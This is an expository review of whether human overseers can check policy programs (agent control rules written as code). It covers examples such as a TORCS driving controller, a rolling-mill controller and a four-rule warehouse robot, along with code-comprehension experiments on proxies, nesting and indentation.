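# Measuring whether human overseers can verify a policy written as code

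## Policies written as code and what checking one involves

A policy is the rule by which an agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a factory controller, chooses its actions. The policy reads values that describe the agent's current state, such as a robot's battery level or a car's position on a track, and gives an action for that state. Learned policies are usually neural networks, which store the rule in thousands or millions of numerical weights from which a person can learn almost nothing. A policy program is a policy written as source code, or as an expression in a small special-purpose language, that a person can read.

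Someone often has to approve or reject a policy before it goes into use, and this person is called the overseer. An overseer can do little with a policy made of a million weights, but can at least try to check one written as twenty lines of code. For that reason, researchers who build policy programs commonly call them interpretable or verifiable. But few researchers have tested whether people who read a policy program notice logic that works against its purpose.

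### A program that drives a car

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, gave an example that is short enough to show whole. Their method learned to drive in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and this program sets the accelerator (in plainer notation than theirs):

```
if TrackPos is between -0.001 and 0.001:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40

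acceleration = 3.97  * (target - RPM now)
             + 0.01  * (sum of target - RPM, last five readings)
             + 48.79 * (previous RPM - RPM now)
```

TrackPos is the car's distance from the middle of the track and RPM is the engine speed. The formula is a PID controller, a standard engineering method for moving a quantity towards a target by combining the present error, the accumulated past error and the latest change. The program sets a slightly higher target engine speed when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track. It uses readings from two of the simulator's 29 sensors.

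### Where policy programs come from

Verma and colleagues found this program by searching over a small language. An engineer first writes a "sketch", a grammar that limits the program's form. In this case, the sketch allowed PID controllers with unknown numbers, joined by if-then-else statements with unknown conditions. Searching that space directly for high reward works badly because a small change to a program can change its reward drastically. They therefore trained a neural network to drive and searched for the program whose actions differed least in total from the network's across a set of recorded situations. During the search, they added situations that the program itself had encountered, because otherwise it would get no guidance when it strayed from the network's path. Without that step, they found no program that could finish a lap.

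Later methods can search without a neural network as a guide. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) looked for programs that decide which job a factory machine should take next. Their method randomly changes a program's structure, tunes the numbers in each variant, and keeps the best one.

Distillation fits a simpler model to the outputs of a trained neural network. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, used it to make roughly 40,000 small policies for control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games, and translated policies into plain step-by-step Python so that they could compare different kinds. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled networks into decision trees with up to 1,024 leaves (end points that each name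 an action) and remarked that such trees often stay too large for people to understand reliably. Pruning makes the trees smaller but can lower their reward. When one lunar-lander tree was cut from 1,024 leaves to 32, its reward fell from 90% of the network's to 78%.

The newest source of these policies is a language model that writes them as ordinary code. One motive is speed. *HuGo* (2026) explains that a language model cannot answer as often as a humanoid robot needs commands, but the code it writes can run at that rate. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) divides the work the same way for video games, where the program plays and the model studies failures between attempts. Another motive is cost. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write complete Python policies for 16 one-player text games. The programs earned an average reward of 0.870,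 against 0.844 for the much larger GPT-5.2-High choosing every move itself. They cost almost nothing to run, while the runs with GPT-5.2 cost about $640.

### Readable by construction

In 2018 Verma and colleagues assumed that their policies were readable because of their form. They described their programs as "compact and human-readable by construction" and wrote that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments". To keep the programs simple, their search allowed at most five nested if-statements, and when two programs had lap times within a second of each other, it kept the one with fewer. The claim of readability sounds reasonable for a program as short as the accelerator rule, but they did not ask anyone to read the programs.

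Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) make much the same claim about longer programs in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, where they call the game-playing policies that a language model wrote for them "inherently interpretable". One of their stated research questions was whether these policies are demonstrably more interpretable than neural networks, and they answered it by reading the best programs themselves. The program with the best average score at repeated rock-paper-scissors is about 340 lines long and combines 32 predictors of the opponent's next move. They also count the comments in the code as part of what makes it interpretable, which is risky because a comment can misdescribe the code. In their best-scoring poker program, the comment on one function describes it as adapting a "bravery" parameter at the start of each game, but the function only records which seat each player has.

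*DiPRL* (2026) likewise describes policy programs as designed to be human-readable. Hu and colleagues write that people can understand, verify and edit their programs, but leave studies with human subjects to future work. Ringer and Tokic are more careful. They count leaves as a proxy for interpretability and say that only user studies can validate it. Kohler and colleagues had earlier criticized research that claims interpretability without trying to evaluate it.

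The habit extends well beyond work on policies. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They could identify only 128 (0.7%) that tested the explanations on people. The count relies on keywords and is surely rough, but they point out that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%. One justification they found in the untested papers was that the method is explainable by design and so needs no experiment, which is the 2018 position almost word for word. Some papers do run such tests. *ReShap* (2026) had people predict a policy's actions and rate their trust in it, but did not have them look for faults.

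### A warehouse robot with four rules

A much simpler policy shows what an overseer is up against. A warehouse robot tries these rules in order and obeys the first one that applies:

1. If the battery is low, drive to the charger.
2. If a person is within two metres and the delivery is not late, stop.
3. If carrying a parcel, drive to the dock.
4. Otherwise, drive to the shelf.

The people who run the warehouse intend that the robot never moves while a person is within two metres. The policy reads four yes/no values (battery low, person near, delivery late, carrying a parcel), so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. A person is near in eight of them:

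| State, with a person within two metres | Number of states | Rule that applies | Action | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery low | 4 | 1 | Drive to the charger | Broken |
| Battery fine, delivery not late | 2 | 2 | Stop | Kept |
| Battery fine, delivery late, carrying a parcel | 1 | 3 | Drive to the dock | Broken |
| Battery fine, delivery late, carrying nothing | 1 | 4 | Drive to the shelf | Broken |

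The policy breaks the intent in 6 of the 16 states. Fixing all 6 requires both deleting the exception for late deliveries ("and the delivery is not late") and moving the rule about people to the top. Deleting the exception alone still leaves 4 bad states, because the battery rule comes first and sends the robot to the charger even when someone is standing there. Moving the rule alone also leaves 4.

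Code like this contains misaligned logic, meaning that it runs without error but acts against the intent in at least one relevant state. A policy without misaligned logic is sound.

### Proof, trial and intent

Someone who sets out to "check" the robot could be asking any of three things, and the answers can differ.

Formal verification uses a computer to prove whether code meets a written property. For the robot the proof is trivial, since a computer can check all 16 states. The policy meets the property "whenever the battery is low, the robot drives to the charger" but fails "whenever a person is within two metres, the robot stops". The result therefore depends on which property somebody thought to write down. Verma and colleagues proved that, for sensor readings within normal limits, their accelerator program always gives a value between −54.53 and 53.03. They admitted that this was of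 little use in TORCS, because the simulator clips the value anyway.

Testing checks whether a policy scores well in trials. If the score counts parcels delivered, and people seldom come near the robot when it is late or low on power, the faulty policy will do well. It may even beat a corrected one, which loses time standing still. A score also applies only to the conditions of the trial. The neural network that guided the 2018 search lapped its training tracks faster than the program did, but it crashed on all four new tracks where the two were compared, while the program finished every race.

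An overseer verifies a policy by inspecting it and judging whether it acts as its users intended in every relevant state (some authors call this validation). The users may have expressed that intent only in an English sentence, or never written it down because it was obvious to everyone involved.

A case from steelmaking shows that a program can score well and provably stay within set limits, yet still fail on new jobs. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write Python controllers for a simulated rolling mill, which squeezes a hot slab in repeated passes until it reaches a target thickness. Their best controller averaged a reward of 55.5 on the eight scenarios used in the search, against 41.0 for a simple hand-written one. An automated prover showed that, for all valid inputs, the controller never rolls the slab too thin,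 never exceeds the permitted reduction and never outputs a negative one. However, it never finished 5 of the 42 jobs they tried outside the range of the search.

In one of those jobs, the slab had to go from 100 mm to 2 mm. At 5.400015 mm, it needed a further reduction of 3.400015 mm, but the mill allowed at most 3.4 mm in one pass. The remainder exceeded that limit by 0.000015 mm, so the branch for the finishing pass did not apply. The program instead used another branch, which set a reduction of 0.5 mm, and the simulator ignores any reduction below 1 mm. The slab's thickness therefore stayed the same, and the same thing happened on every pass until the episode ended. None of the 11 written properties required the slab to make progress. Siboni and colleagues correctly note that a single extra line would have flagged the fault, but someone would first have had to think of it.

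The program is readable Python, and Siboni and colleagues say that a domain expert can inspect each decision in it, but that manual inspection does not scale to the dozens of candidates that one search produces. They built the automatic audit for this reason. To catch the error by reading the program, a reader would have had to consider that a comparison might fail by a tiny margin and also know how the simulator treats small reductions, which the faulty branches do not show. The audit also needed checking. At one stage, a defect in it led the prover to "prove" a further property for 63 programs using stale values.

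### The argument that policy programs are checkable

Papers that call policy programs checkable seldom spell out why. The reasoning seems to need four premises:

1. The code fixes the policy's behaviour.
2. People can read the code.
3. People who can read the code can predict what the policy will do in every relevant state.
4. People who can predict what it will do will notice where that conflicts with the intent.

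If all four hold, an overseer who reads a policy program will catch misaligned logic in it.

Code fixes a policy's behaviour almost by definition, but there are some qualifications. The rock-paper-scissors program breaks ties at random, so its code fixes only the odds of each move. The programs in *HuGo* can keep a memory from one moment to the next, which then has to count as part of the state. Code also fixes only the actions, and their consequences depend on the world, as the rolling mill showed. It is also fairly safe to assume that people can read the code, provided the program is short and they know the language.

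The last two premises, about prediction and about noticing, are empirical claims about what people manage to do. They have to be established by experiments with people, not by examining the code. Researchers have run a few such experiments, on policy programs and on robot rules in temporal logic (a formal language for saying what must always or eventually happen).

There are reasons to doubt the step from reading to predicting. The scheduling program of Hu and colleagues has only two conditions. The first is a weighted sum of five measures of the factory's situation, each between 0 and 1:

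```
1.00 + 0.79 * (imbalance of load between machines)
     - 0.84 * (share of machines free)
     + 1.20 * (share of operations ready to start)
     - 0.84 * (imbalance of remaining time between jobs)
     - 1.84 * (spread of the remaining operation times)
```

If the sum is above zero, the job with the most work remaining goes first. This rule applies when all five measures are 0.5, because the sum is 0.235. If the last measure rises to 0.7, the sum drops to −0.133. The program then moves on to its second weighted sum, which is 0.307, and the job with the fewest remaining operations goes first. Anyone with a calculator can work this out for one state, but saying in general when the program switches requires picturing a boundary in five dimensions. Kohler and colleagues make a similar distinction within simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a policy's action from its text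 and a given state. They separate the difficulty of working out a single action from the difficulty of reading through the entire policy. Yes/no inputs are also a problem because each new one doubles the number of states, so four inputs give 16 states and twenty give more than a million.

An overseer who can predict what the robot will do may still fail to notice a problem in its policy. Suppose the overseer spots the exception for late deliveries and has it removed. The second rule now reads "if a person is within two metres, stop", which matches the intent almost word for word, and the battery rule also looks sensible. If asked what the robot does when its battery is low and a person is standing in front of it, the overseer would probably give the right answer within seconds. But nobody asks, so the overseer has to think of that combination unprompted.

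## How researchers measure whether people understand code

An overseer would probably call the warehouse robot's four rules easy to read. If asked what the robot does when its battery is low and nobody is near, they would correctly answer that it drives to the charger. But they could still approve the policy, even though it breaks the intent in 6 of its 16 states.

An overseer who calls the rules easy is rating their readability, which is how easy people think code is to read. Predicting the policy's action is evidence of comprehensibility, which is how easily a reader can form a correct picture of what the code does. Approving or rejecting the policy is verification, which requires the overseer to know what the policy should do as well as what it does.

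Researchers have often confused readability with comprehensibility. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (Feitelson, 2021) points out that a much-cited study of readability asked people to score code by how easy it was to understand. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) reviewed 95 experiments and found seven that used the word "readability" although they measured comprehension. The review also cites evidence that readability and comprehensibility do not always go together.

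### A task and a measure

Researchers cannot observe understanding directly, so they give people a task involving a piece of code and measure how well or how fast they do it. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) calls this combination of task and measure a comprehension proxy. For example, the task might be predicting a program's output, and the measure might be the time the prediction takes.

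The task determines what kind of understanding the result reflects. A reader can count how many of the robot's rules mention the battery by scanning for the word. Saying what the robot does in a given state requires working through the rules in order, and a reader has to understand the policy as a whole to explain what it is for. Feitelson grades tasks similarly, from recognising words and structure up to grasping the underlying concepts. He puts predicting an output in the middle if the code stays on the screen, because a reader can follow the code one instruction at a time, as a computer would, without knowing its purpose. A correct prediction is better evidence of understanding if the researcher hides the code first.

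Researchers have no agreed definition of comprehension that they could use to decide which task is right. Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, complains that they define it implicitly as whatever their tasks measure. Results can therefore depend on the task. A 1983 experiment on indentation found some effect when people answered questions about a 102-line program. A later replication found no important effect, but its participants had to predict what 17-line functions would print. Feitelson suspects that indentation hardly matters for that task with such short code, but that it may still matter elsewhere.

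### Forty years of experiments

The experiments that Wyrich and colleagues reviewed appeared between 1979 and 2019. Arvan and colleagues added later ones, up to March 2026, and counted the tasks again. Some experiments used several tasks and so appear in more than one row:

| What participants had to do | Number of experiments |
|---|---|
| Answer questions about the code | 37 |
| Predict its output | 30 |
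| Summarize it | 25 |
| Rate how comprehensible it is | 13 |
| Find a bug | 9 |
| Fix a bug | 4 |
| Decide whether it is correct | 1 |

Deciding whether code is correct is the closest of these tasks to an overseer's job. Only one experiment included it, a 2019 study of readability by Johnson and colleagues. Being asked to find a bug is a little different, because the request implies that there is one. Most of the questions in the top row aren't about correctness either. Arvan and colleagues sorted 111 such questions from earlier studies and found that 34 required the reader to simulate the program's execution, 30 were about its syntax and 27 were about the function of the program or its parts.

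Of the 95 earlier experiments, 67 investigated what affects comprehension, such as naming or experience. The other 28 looked for correlations with comprehension, often to find new ways of measuring it. Wyrich and colleagues were surprised to find none that investigated what comprehension itself affects. The few researchers who had people look for bugs used their success as a measure of comprehension. This assumed that people who understand code better find more bugs, so the researchers could not test whether they do.

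### Which proxies agree with experienced engineers

Arvan and colleagues tested which of the many proxies in use match the judgement of professionals. They took eight Java methods (short, named pieces of a program) from popular open-source projects. Each had 18 to 22 lines and used only Java's standard data types, so readers did not need to know the project it came from. The researchers removed the comments that explained the code but kept the original names.

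Five experienced software engineers ranked the eight methods by how hard they were to understand. They used the Delphi method, which moves a panel towards agreement over several anonymous rounds. In the first round, each engineer described what every method did, ranked the methods and gave reasons. In the second, they read one another's reasons and could change their rankings. In the third, they argued over the remaining disagreements in an online forum. The number of pairs of methods that some engineers ranked in opposite orders fell from 13 to 4, out of 28 possible pairs.

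Then 44 computer science undergraduates at two American universities worked through the same methods in random order. For each method, they described what it did, predicted its output for one input, answered a question about its syntax, and rated its difficulty. For a method that checks whether a project name is valid, the output question was what it would return for a given name, while the syntax question was only whether a certain constant appeared in a condition. The researchers combined these tasks with times, correctness and ratings to get 14 proxies.

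Each proxy, averaged over the students, ranks the eight methods from easiest to hardest. Arvan and colleagues compared each of these rankings with the engineers' average ranking using Kendall's rank correlation. If there are no ties, this is the number of pairs of methods that are in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

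| Proxy | Correlation with the engineers' ranking |
|---|---|
| Time to predict the output | 0.86 |
| Time to predict the output, correct answers only | 0.79 |
| Time to write a summary | 0.71 |
| Rating of the task's difficulty | 0.64 |
| Rating of the code's difficulty | 0.50 |
| Time spent reading before the questions | 0.50 |
| Time to answer the syntax question | −0.21 |
| Correctness of the syntax answer | −0.37 |

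The correlation of 0.86 means that 26 of the 28 pairs came out in the same order. Questions about syntax were such a poor measure that Arvan and colleagues advise caution about earlier studies that relied on them, including one that reported benefits from richer visual displays of code. They recommend that future studies measure how long people take to predict a program's output.

That is reasonable advice for comparing pieces of code, but the evidence is limited. With only eight methods, just the top five of the 14 correlations were statistically significant, and the negative ones could be due to chance. The engineers' ranking also records perceived difficulty, which engineers may judge partly by how long they needed. That would favour proxies based on time. The correlations show which code is harder, not which readers have understood it. Arvan and colleagues left out debugging tasks, partly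 because they are expensive to run, so their results cannot show which proxy best predicts whether a reader will catch a fault.

### Why fast readers can be wrong

Time and correctness often give different results as measures of comprehension. In the experiment by Arvan and colleagues, students who rated themselves above their classmates as programmers predicted more outputs correctly, but they were not noticeably faster. In *Evidence Profiles for Validity Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments* (2023), Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and colleagues found seven studies that had compared common measures of comprehension. Five supported the view that different measures do not correlate, and two contradicted it.

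Feitelson offers an explanation, based on an experiment with loops by Ajami and colleagues. Programmers are used to loops that count up from zero and stop just before a limit. People took a little longer when a loop counted down, and made more mistakes when it started or stopped at an unusual value. Ajami and colleagues suggested that time reflects how difficult the code is, while the error rate reflects how far the code departs from what the reader expects. A reader who recognises a familiar pattern may assume it works as usual and miss a small change.

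Surprise is probably the greater danger for an overseer. An overseer may read the robot's second rule quickly because it looks like an ordinary safety rule ("if a person is within two metres ... stop"). Researchers who recorded only reading time would then class the policy as easy.

Some researchers combine accuracy and time into one score by dividing the share of correct answers by the time taken. Someone who gets half the answers right in one minute then scores the same as someone who gets all of them right in two. Feitelson warns against combining the measures when the code may be misleading, and an overseer usually has to assume that it may be.

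### Who takes part

Just over half of the 95 experiments that Wyrich and colleagues reviewed tested only students, and nine tested only professionals. Most of the rest mixed students with professionals or university staff. Researchers routinely list this as a limitation but seldom explain what difference it makes. Muñoz Barón and colleagues counted 409 mentions of possible threats to validity across the same experiments, only 31 of which cited supporting evidence.

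Experience usually seems to affect comprehension. Muñoz Barón and colleagues found 37 studies in which it did and 12 in which it did not. The choice of participants may also determine which features of code appear important. Of 13 studies of program length, some found that it affected comprehension, but none of those that tested only professionals did. The sample is small, but it suggests that findings from students may exaggerate how much length hinders professionals.

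Years in the job are only a rough guide, however. According to Feitelson, performance tends to level off after a few years unless people make a special effort to improve. He also separates technical knowledge, such as knowledge of the programming language, from knowledge of the field where the program will be used. An overseer may need both. A computer science student could follow the steel-rolling program from the previous section line by line without knowing that the simulator ignores very small reductions. An engineer at a rolling mill might suspect a problem with small reductions but be unable to follow the Python.

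Arvan and colleagues argue that researchers can keep using students if they choose a reliable proxy. Their data support this for ranking short pieces of code by difficulty, since the students' times put the methods in nearly the same order as the engineers did. But two groups can agree on which code is hardest and still differ greatly in how many faults they find. Researchers therefore cannot use a study of students to estimate how often professional overseers would catch misaligned logic.

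### From understanding to verifying

Verifying a policy program takes more than understanding it. Even if readers do well on a comprehension test, several other things have to be true before anyone can rely on their verdicts.

Participants' scores have to come from understanding the code. Feitelson warns that participants look for shortcuts, and he describes an experiment in which the code contained one. The program converted names such as "word_count" to the style "wordCount". It had one helper function to capitalise a word's first letter and another to make it lower-case, and the planted fault was a call to the lower-case helper instead of the capitalising one. The program had no need for the lower-case helper and never called the capitalising one, so a reader could have become suspicious without working out what the program did.

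A reader's understanding may also be genuine but incomplete. In the 1980s, Littman and colleagues watched programmers modify a 250-line personnel-records program. Some systematically traced how data moved between its parts, while others read only what they thought they needed. As Wyrich recounts, the systematic readers were more successful. Littman and colleagues called a reader's mental model "weak" if the reader knows what each part does, and "strong" if the reader also knows how the parts affect one another when the program runs. An overseer with a weak model of the robot knows that one rule sends it to the charger and another stops it for people. Only an overseer with a strong model also knows that the first rule overrides the second when the battery is low. Asking what the robot does in a single state may not distinguish these two overseers, and it leaves the other 15 states untested.

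Finding bugs requires understanding what a program should do as well as what it does. Wyrich describes Gilmore's theory of debugging, in which people find bugs by detecting a mismatch between their idea of the program and their idea of the problem it should solve. Comprehension tests seldom check whether people understand the problem. For example, a student can correctly predict what a method returns without knowing what it should return.

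Readers especially need to know the intent of code when something is missing from it. Feitelson repeats an old distinction between errors of commission, which a reader can see in the text, and errors of omission, which a reader can notice only with some prior idea of what the code is meant to do. The robot's exception for late deliveries is an error of commission. Once someone deletes it, the remaining fault is an error of omission, because the battery rule contains nothing about people.

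Finally, readers have to notice the conflict. Gilmore argued that people detect bugs while they are still working out what the program does, rather than by first understanding it fully and then comparing it with the intent. If he is right, an overseer who reads the code first and thinks about the intent afterwards may already have missed the bug.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured how often people miss faults in code under favourable conditions. Thirty-five students, academics and software developers each wrote one short Java method on their own and another with the help of a language model. They then rated how well they understood each method, and the median rating was 5 out of 5 for both. Next, the experimenters put four faults into each method, for example by reversing a condition or changing a plus to a minus, and asked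 the participants to find them. The participants could see a description of what the method should do while they searched.

On average, participants found 88.5% of the faults in code they had written themselves and 80% in code they had produced with the model. Understanding seemed to help, since people who rated their understanding higher found faults faster. Memory also helped. For 59% of the faults they found in their own code, participants said they had remembered the original.

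Oertel and colleagues also gave each participant a third method, prepared by someone else, that contained five faults. This is closer to an overseer's position, because the participants had read the description but had never seen the code. They found 66.9% of the faults, and 17 of the 134 places they marked as faulty were correct. However, they were checking a single short method and knew it contained faults.

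## Program size and nesting depth

In a study by Oertel and colleagues, people missed about a third of the faults in a single short method that someone else had prepared. It seems natural to expect worse results with longer code or with conditions nested inside other conditions. Style guides often advise programmers against both, and Verma and colleagues followed similar advice when they allowed at most five nested if-statements in their driving programs. Most experiments on size and nesting measure how fast people read code or how well they predict its output, and very few ask people whether the code is wrong.

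### Measures of size and structure

The most common measure of size is the number of lines. This depends on layout, since a programmer can often combine two lines into one, so some researchers count symbols (names, numbers and operators) instead. The condition "person near and not late" has four symbols: the names "person near" and "late", and the operators "and" and "not".

Structure can be measured in several ways. The nesting depth of a statement is the number of conditions or loops that enclose it, and a program's nesting depth is that of its most deeply enclosed statement. Another measure is the depth of the syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of a piece of code combine. In the tree for the condition above, "and" is at the top, "person near" and "not" are below it, and "late" is below "not", so the tree is three levels deep. Researchers who study robot rules in temporal logic use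 this depth. The number of paths counts the different routes through a program from start to end. Cyclomatic complexity, an old and popular metric, counts the points where the code branches.

These measures can give different results for the same code. In Python, a chain of alternatives written with "elif" (short for "else if") appears at a single indentation level, but the parser stores each alternative inside the "else" of the one before it. A chain of ten therefore looks flat to a reader but has a deep syntax tree, so anyone who proposes a depth limit has to say which depth they mean.

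### One policy in two forms

The four rules of the warehouse robot translate directly into a flat program, where "return" gives the action and ends the program:

```
if battery_low:
    return "charger"
if person_near and not late:
    return "stop"
if carrying:
    return "dock"
return "shelf"
```

The next program gives the same action in all 16 states, but it is nested and starts by asking whether a person is near:

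```
if person_near:
    if battery_low:
        return "charger"
    else:
        if late:
            if carrying:
                return "dock"
            else:
                return "shelf"
        else:
            return "stop"
else:
    if battery_low:
        return "charger"
    else:
        if carrying:
            return "dock"
        else:
            return "shelf"
```

| Measure | Flat version | Nested version |
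|---|---|---|
| Lines | 7 | 19 |
| Nesting depth | 1 | 4 |
| Paths | 4 | 7 |
| Times the code mentions an input | 4 | 6 |

The nested version is larger and deeper on every measure, but it isn't always harder to read. Suppose an overseer wants to know when the robot drives to the dock. In the flat version, the line above that action mentions only the parcel. The overseer has to remember that the program reaches this rule only if neither earlier rule applied, and then work out that the battery must be fine and that either nobody is near or the delivery is late. Working this out means negating a condition that already contains a "not".

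In the nested version, the lines that enclose the first "dock" give all the conditions for reaching it: a person is near, the battery is fine, the delivery is late and the robot is carrying a parcel. The overseer has to keep these four conditions in mind, match each "else" to its "if", and find the second "dock", which covers the states with nobody near.

The difference matters more when the overseer checks the intent that the robot never moves while a person is within two metres. In the nested version, the first 11 lines handle every state with a person nearby. Three of the four actions in those lines move the robot, so an overseer can see the problem without working through any particular state. In the flat version, they still have to think, unprompted, of the case where the battery is low and a person is nearby.

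The nested version has this advantage only because its outermost condition is the one the intent is about. For a different intent, such as "whenever the battery is low, the robot drives to the charger", the flat version is better, because an overseer needs to read only its first two lines. In the nested version, they have to check two separate places. The best form of a policy may therefore depend on what the overseer is checking, which none of the measures in the table takes into account.

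### How much behaviour a line can add

The length of a policy is also a poor measure of how much behaviour there is to check. Suppose an engineer gives the robot a sensor for blocked aisles and adds one rule to the flat version that makes the robot wait if the aisle is blocked. This adds two lines to the program but doubles the number of states from 16 to 32.

The new rule governs more or fewer of those states depending on where the engineer puts it. At the top, it applies whenever the aisle is blocked, which is 16 of the 32 states. Just above the last line, it applies only when the robot would otherwise have driven to the shelf, which is 3 of the 32. The two programs have the same length, depth and number of paths, but their actions differ in 13 states.

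A long program can also be easy to check. The engineer could write the original policy as a table with one row for each of its 16 states. This would be longer than the flat version, but an overseer could compare each row with the intent without remembering any other row. The method soon becomes impractical as inputs are added, because a policy with ten yes/no inputs would need 1,024 rows. By contrast, the factory-scheduling program of Hu and colleagues is short but hard to check.

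### How structure affects predictions

In 2019, Ajami, Woodbridge and Feitelson, in *Syntax, Predicates, Idioms*, compared different ways of writing the same logic. They recruited 220 professional programmers for an online experiment that looked like a game. Each piece of code tested whether a number was in any of two, three or four ranges, and participants had to type the digit that the code would print. The simplest version used one flat condition:

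```
0 < x < 10  or  20 < x < 30  or  40 < x < 50
```

Other versions spread the test over nested if-statements, nested the parts of the condition in brackets, negated the condition, or used a loop to go through the ranges. These are some of the results for three ranges:

| Comparison | Average time for a correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flat condition / nested if-statements | 19.2 s / 17.1 s | 8% / 18% |
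| Flat condition / condition that splits the ranges in half, then again | 18.6 s / 22.4 s | 8% / 25% |
| Flat condition / negation of everything outside the ranges | 24.0 s / 26.7 s | 8% / 36% |
| Nested if-statements / loops | 17.8 s / 40.5 s | 21% / 39% |

The times in each row come only from people who answered both versions correctly, which is why the figure for the flat condition varies.

Loops had the clearest effect, more than doubling the time. This is somewhat reassuring for overseers of simple policies, which often consist of conditions without loops. Negation is more worrying, because more than a third of the answers were wrong when the code listed everything outside the ranges and put "not" in front of the whole list. Readers of flat rules have to do something similar in their heads, because reaching the third rule means that neither the first nor the second applied.

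The comparison with nested if-statements is harder to interpret. Ajami and colleagues reported no significant difference in errors, but they tested only whether the flat condition was harder. Their p-value of 0.999 implies that a test in the opposite direction would have given about 0.001, which is strong evidence that people made more mistakes with the nested version. However, the flat version could print only one of two digits, while the nested version could print any of seven, so someone who misread the flat version was much more likely to give the right answer anyway.

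One pair of conditions comes close to isolating nesting depth. For three ranges, they look like this:

```
x > 0 and x < 50 and (x < 10 or (x > 20 and (x < 30 or x > 40)))

x > 0 and x < 50 and (x < 10 or x > 20 and x < 30 or x > 40)
```

Two conditions have the same comparisons in the same order and differ only in their brackets, which are nested three levels deep in one and one level deep in the other. People who solved both took 23.7 seconds on the deeper condition and 21.6 on the shallower one, a difference that could easily be chance. The error rates were 18% and 20%, respectively. The condition that repeatedly split the ranges in half caused more errors than the flat one, but it also listed the numbers out of order, so depth may not have been the reason.

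Adding ranges made the task somewhat harder. Three ranges took 16.5% longer than two, and errors rose from 15% to 21%. Going from three to four made no statistically significant difference to either measure. The nested if-statements took up many more lines than the single conditions, but people read them slightly faster, so length alone did not seem to matter. However, the versions also differed in nesting and in the size of each condition, so one effect may have hidden another.

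Ajami and colleagues chose numbers that made participants work through the whole condition, and they avoided values at the edges of a range. That was sensible for measuring difficulty, but an overseer often needs to check those edges, such as the one where the rolling-mill controller in the first section failed.

### Indentation displays nesting

Programmers usually indent nested code, which means that they start each inner line further to the right. Indentation is separate from nesting depth. Removing the spaces from the nested robot policy would leave its depth at 4, but a reader would find it much harder to see which "else" belongs to which "if". (In Python the result would not run, because the language uses indentation to mark where blocks begin and end.)

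*Indentation in Source Code* (Morzeck, Hanenberg and colleagues, 2023) measured how much indentation helps readers. Ten students and ten professional developers read four practice programs in Java, then 12 more in random order, and had to say what each would print. Each of the 12 had 48 lines of nested if-statements and print commands, with very simple conditions. Participants took 48 seconds on average with indentation and 134 seconds without it, or 179% longer.

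This seems to be because indentation lets readers skip code. In some programs, the outer conditions were false, so a reader could skip everything inside them. In others, the outer conditions were true, so the reader had to check each inner one.

| Type of program | Indented | Not indented |
|---|---|---|
| Reader must check the inner conditions | 60 s | 145 s |
| Mixed | 43 s | 146 s |
| Reader can skip the inner conditions | 39 s | 144 s |

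With indentation, people were faster when they could skip more code. Without it, they took about the same time on every type, probably because they had to read the inner code to find where it ended. The size of the effect is a little uncertain because Morzeck and colleagues timed people by hand and kept timing after a wrong answer, so mistakes also increased the times.

A follow-up experiment in 2024 addressed that problem by recording the time of each person's first answer and counting errors separately. The researchers also tried to predict the size of the effect. For indented code, they counted one step for each condition on the reader's route, each "else" the reader jumps to, and the final result. For unindented code, they added a step for every "if" and "else" in the branches that indentation would have let the reader skip. They then generated programs in which the two counts differed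 by 0, 2 or 4 steps.

Each of the 27 participants read 90 of these programs, which had seven if-statements in 29 lines. They took 113% longer without indentation, and their error rate rose from 3% to 17%. The ratio of time without indentation to time with it grew from 1.75 to 2.10 to 2.45 as the amount of skippable code increased. The prediction was imperfect, because it implied no difference for the programs with the least skippable code. Every participant was slower without indentation, but the growth in the ratio was statistically significant for only 13 of the 27.

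An earlier eye-tracking experiment found no such effect. *Indentation* (Bauer, Siegmund and colleagues, 2019) compared code with no indentation and with two, four or eight spaces. This was the replication, mentioned in the previous section, of a 1983 experiment that used a much longer program. The researchers recruited 39 people, mostly students, but could analyse only 22 because a bug had prevented the program order from being randomised for the rest. Typical times were between 85 and 98 seconds at every indentation level, and neither accuracy nor eye movements differed reliably.

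The results probably differ because the experiments used different code. Bauer and colleagues used programs with 17 lines and two blocks each, such as a loop with an if-statement inside it. Participants had to work through the loop several times and keep track of changing values. That takes most of the time whether or not the code is indented, and there is little code to skip. The later experiments required almost no calculation, so people spent their time finding the next relevant line.

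Bauer and colleagues also tested a subtler difference, the number of spaces rather than whether to indent at all, although they did include unindented code. Their experiment collected only 88 answers, compared with 240 for Morzeck and colleagues and 2,430 in the follow-up. They calculated that they would have needed about 304 participants to detect a small effect. They suggested that indentation might matter more in longer or more deeply nested code, which fits the later results.

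A policy made of nested conditions is much more like the code in the later experiments than like loops over lists of numbers. Policies in special-purpose languages, unlike those in Python, may not be indented, particularly if a search program prints them as one long expression. These experiments are a good reason to indent them. But the indented and unindented versions had the same nesting, so the results do not show whether nested policies are harder to check than flat ones.

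### Asking people whether the code is correct

Few experiments vary nesting or length directly. In *Exploring how Feature Granularity and Data-Flow Complexity Affect Code Comprehension*, Böhm, Maurer and colleagues (2026) argue that popular complexity metrics lack empirical support and that comprehension studies rely on small pieces of code. They propose an online experiment on how the connections between parts of a program affect comprehension.

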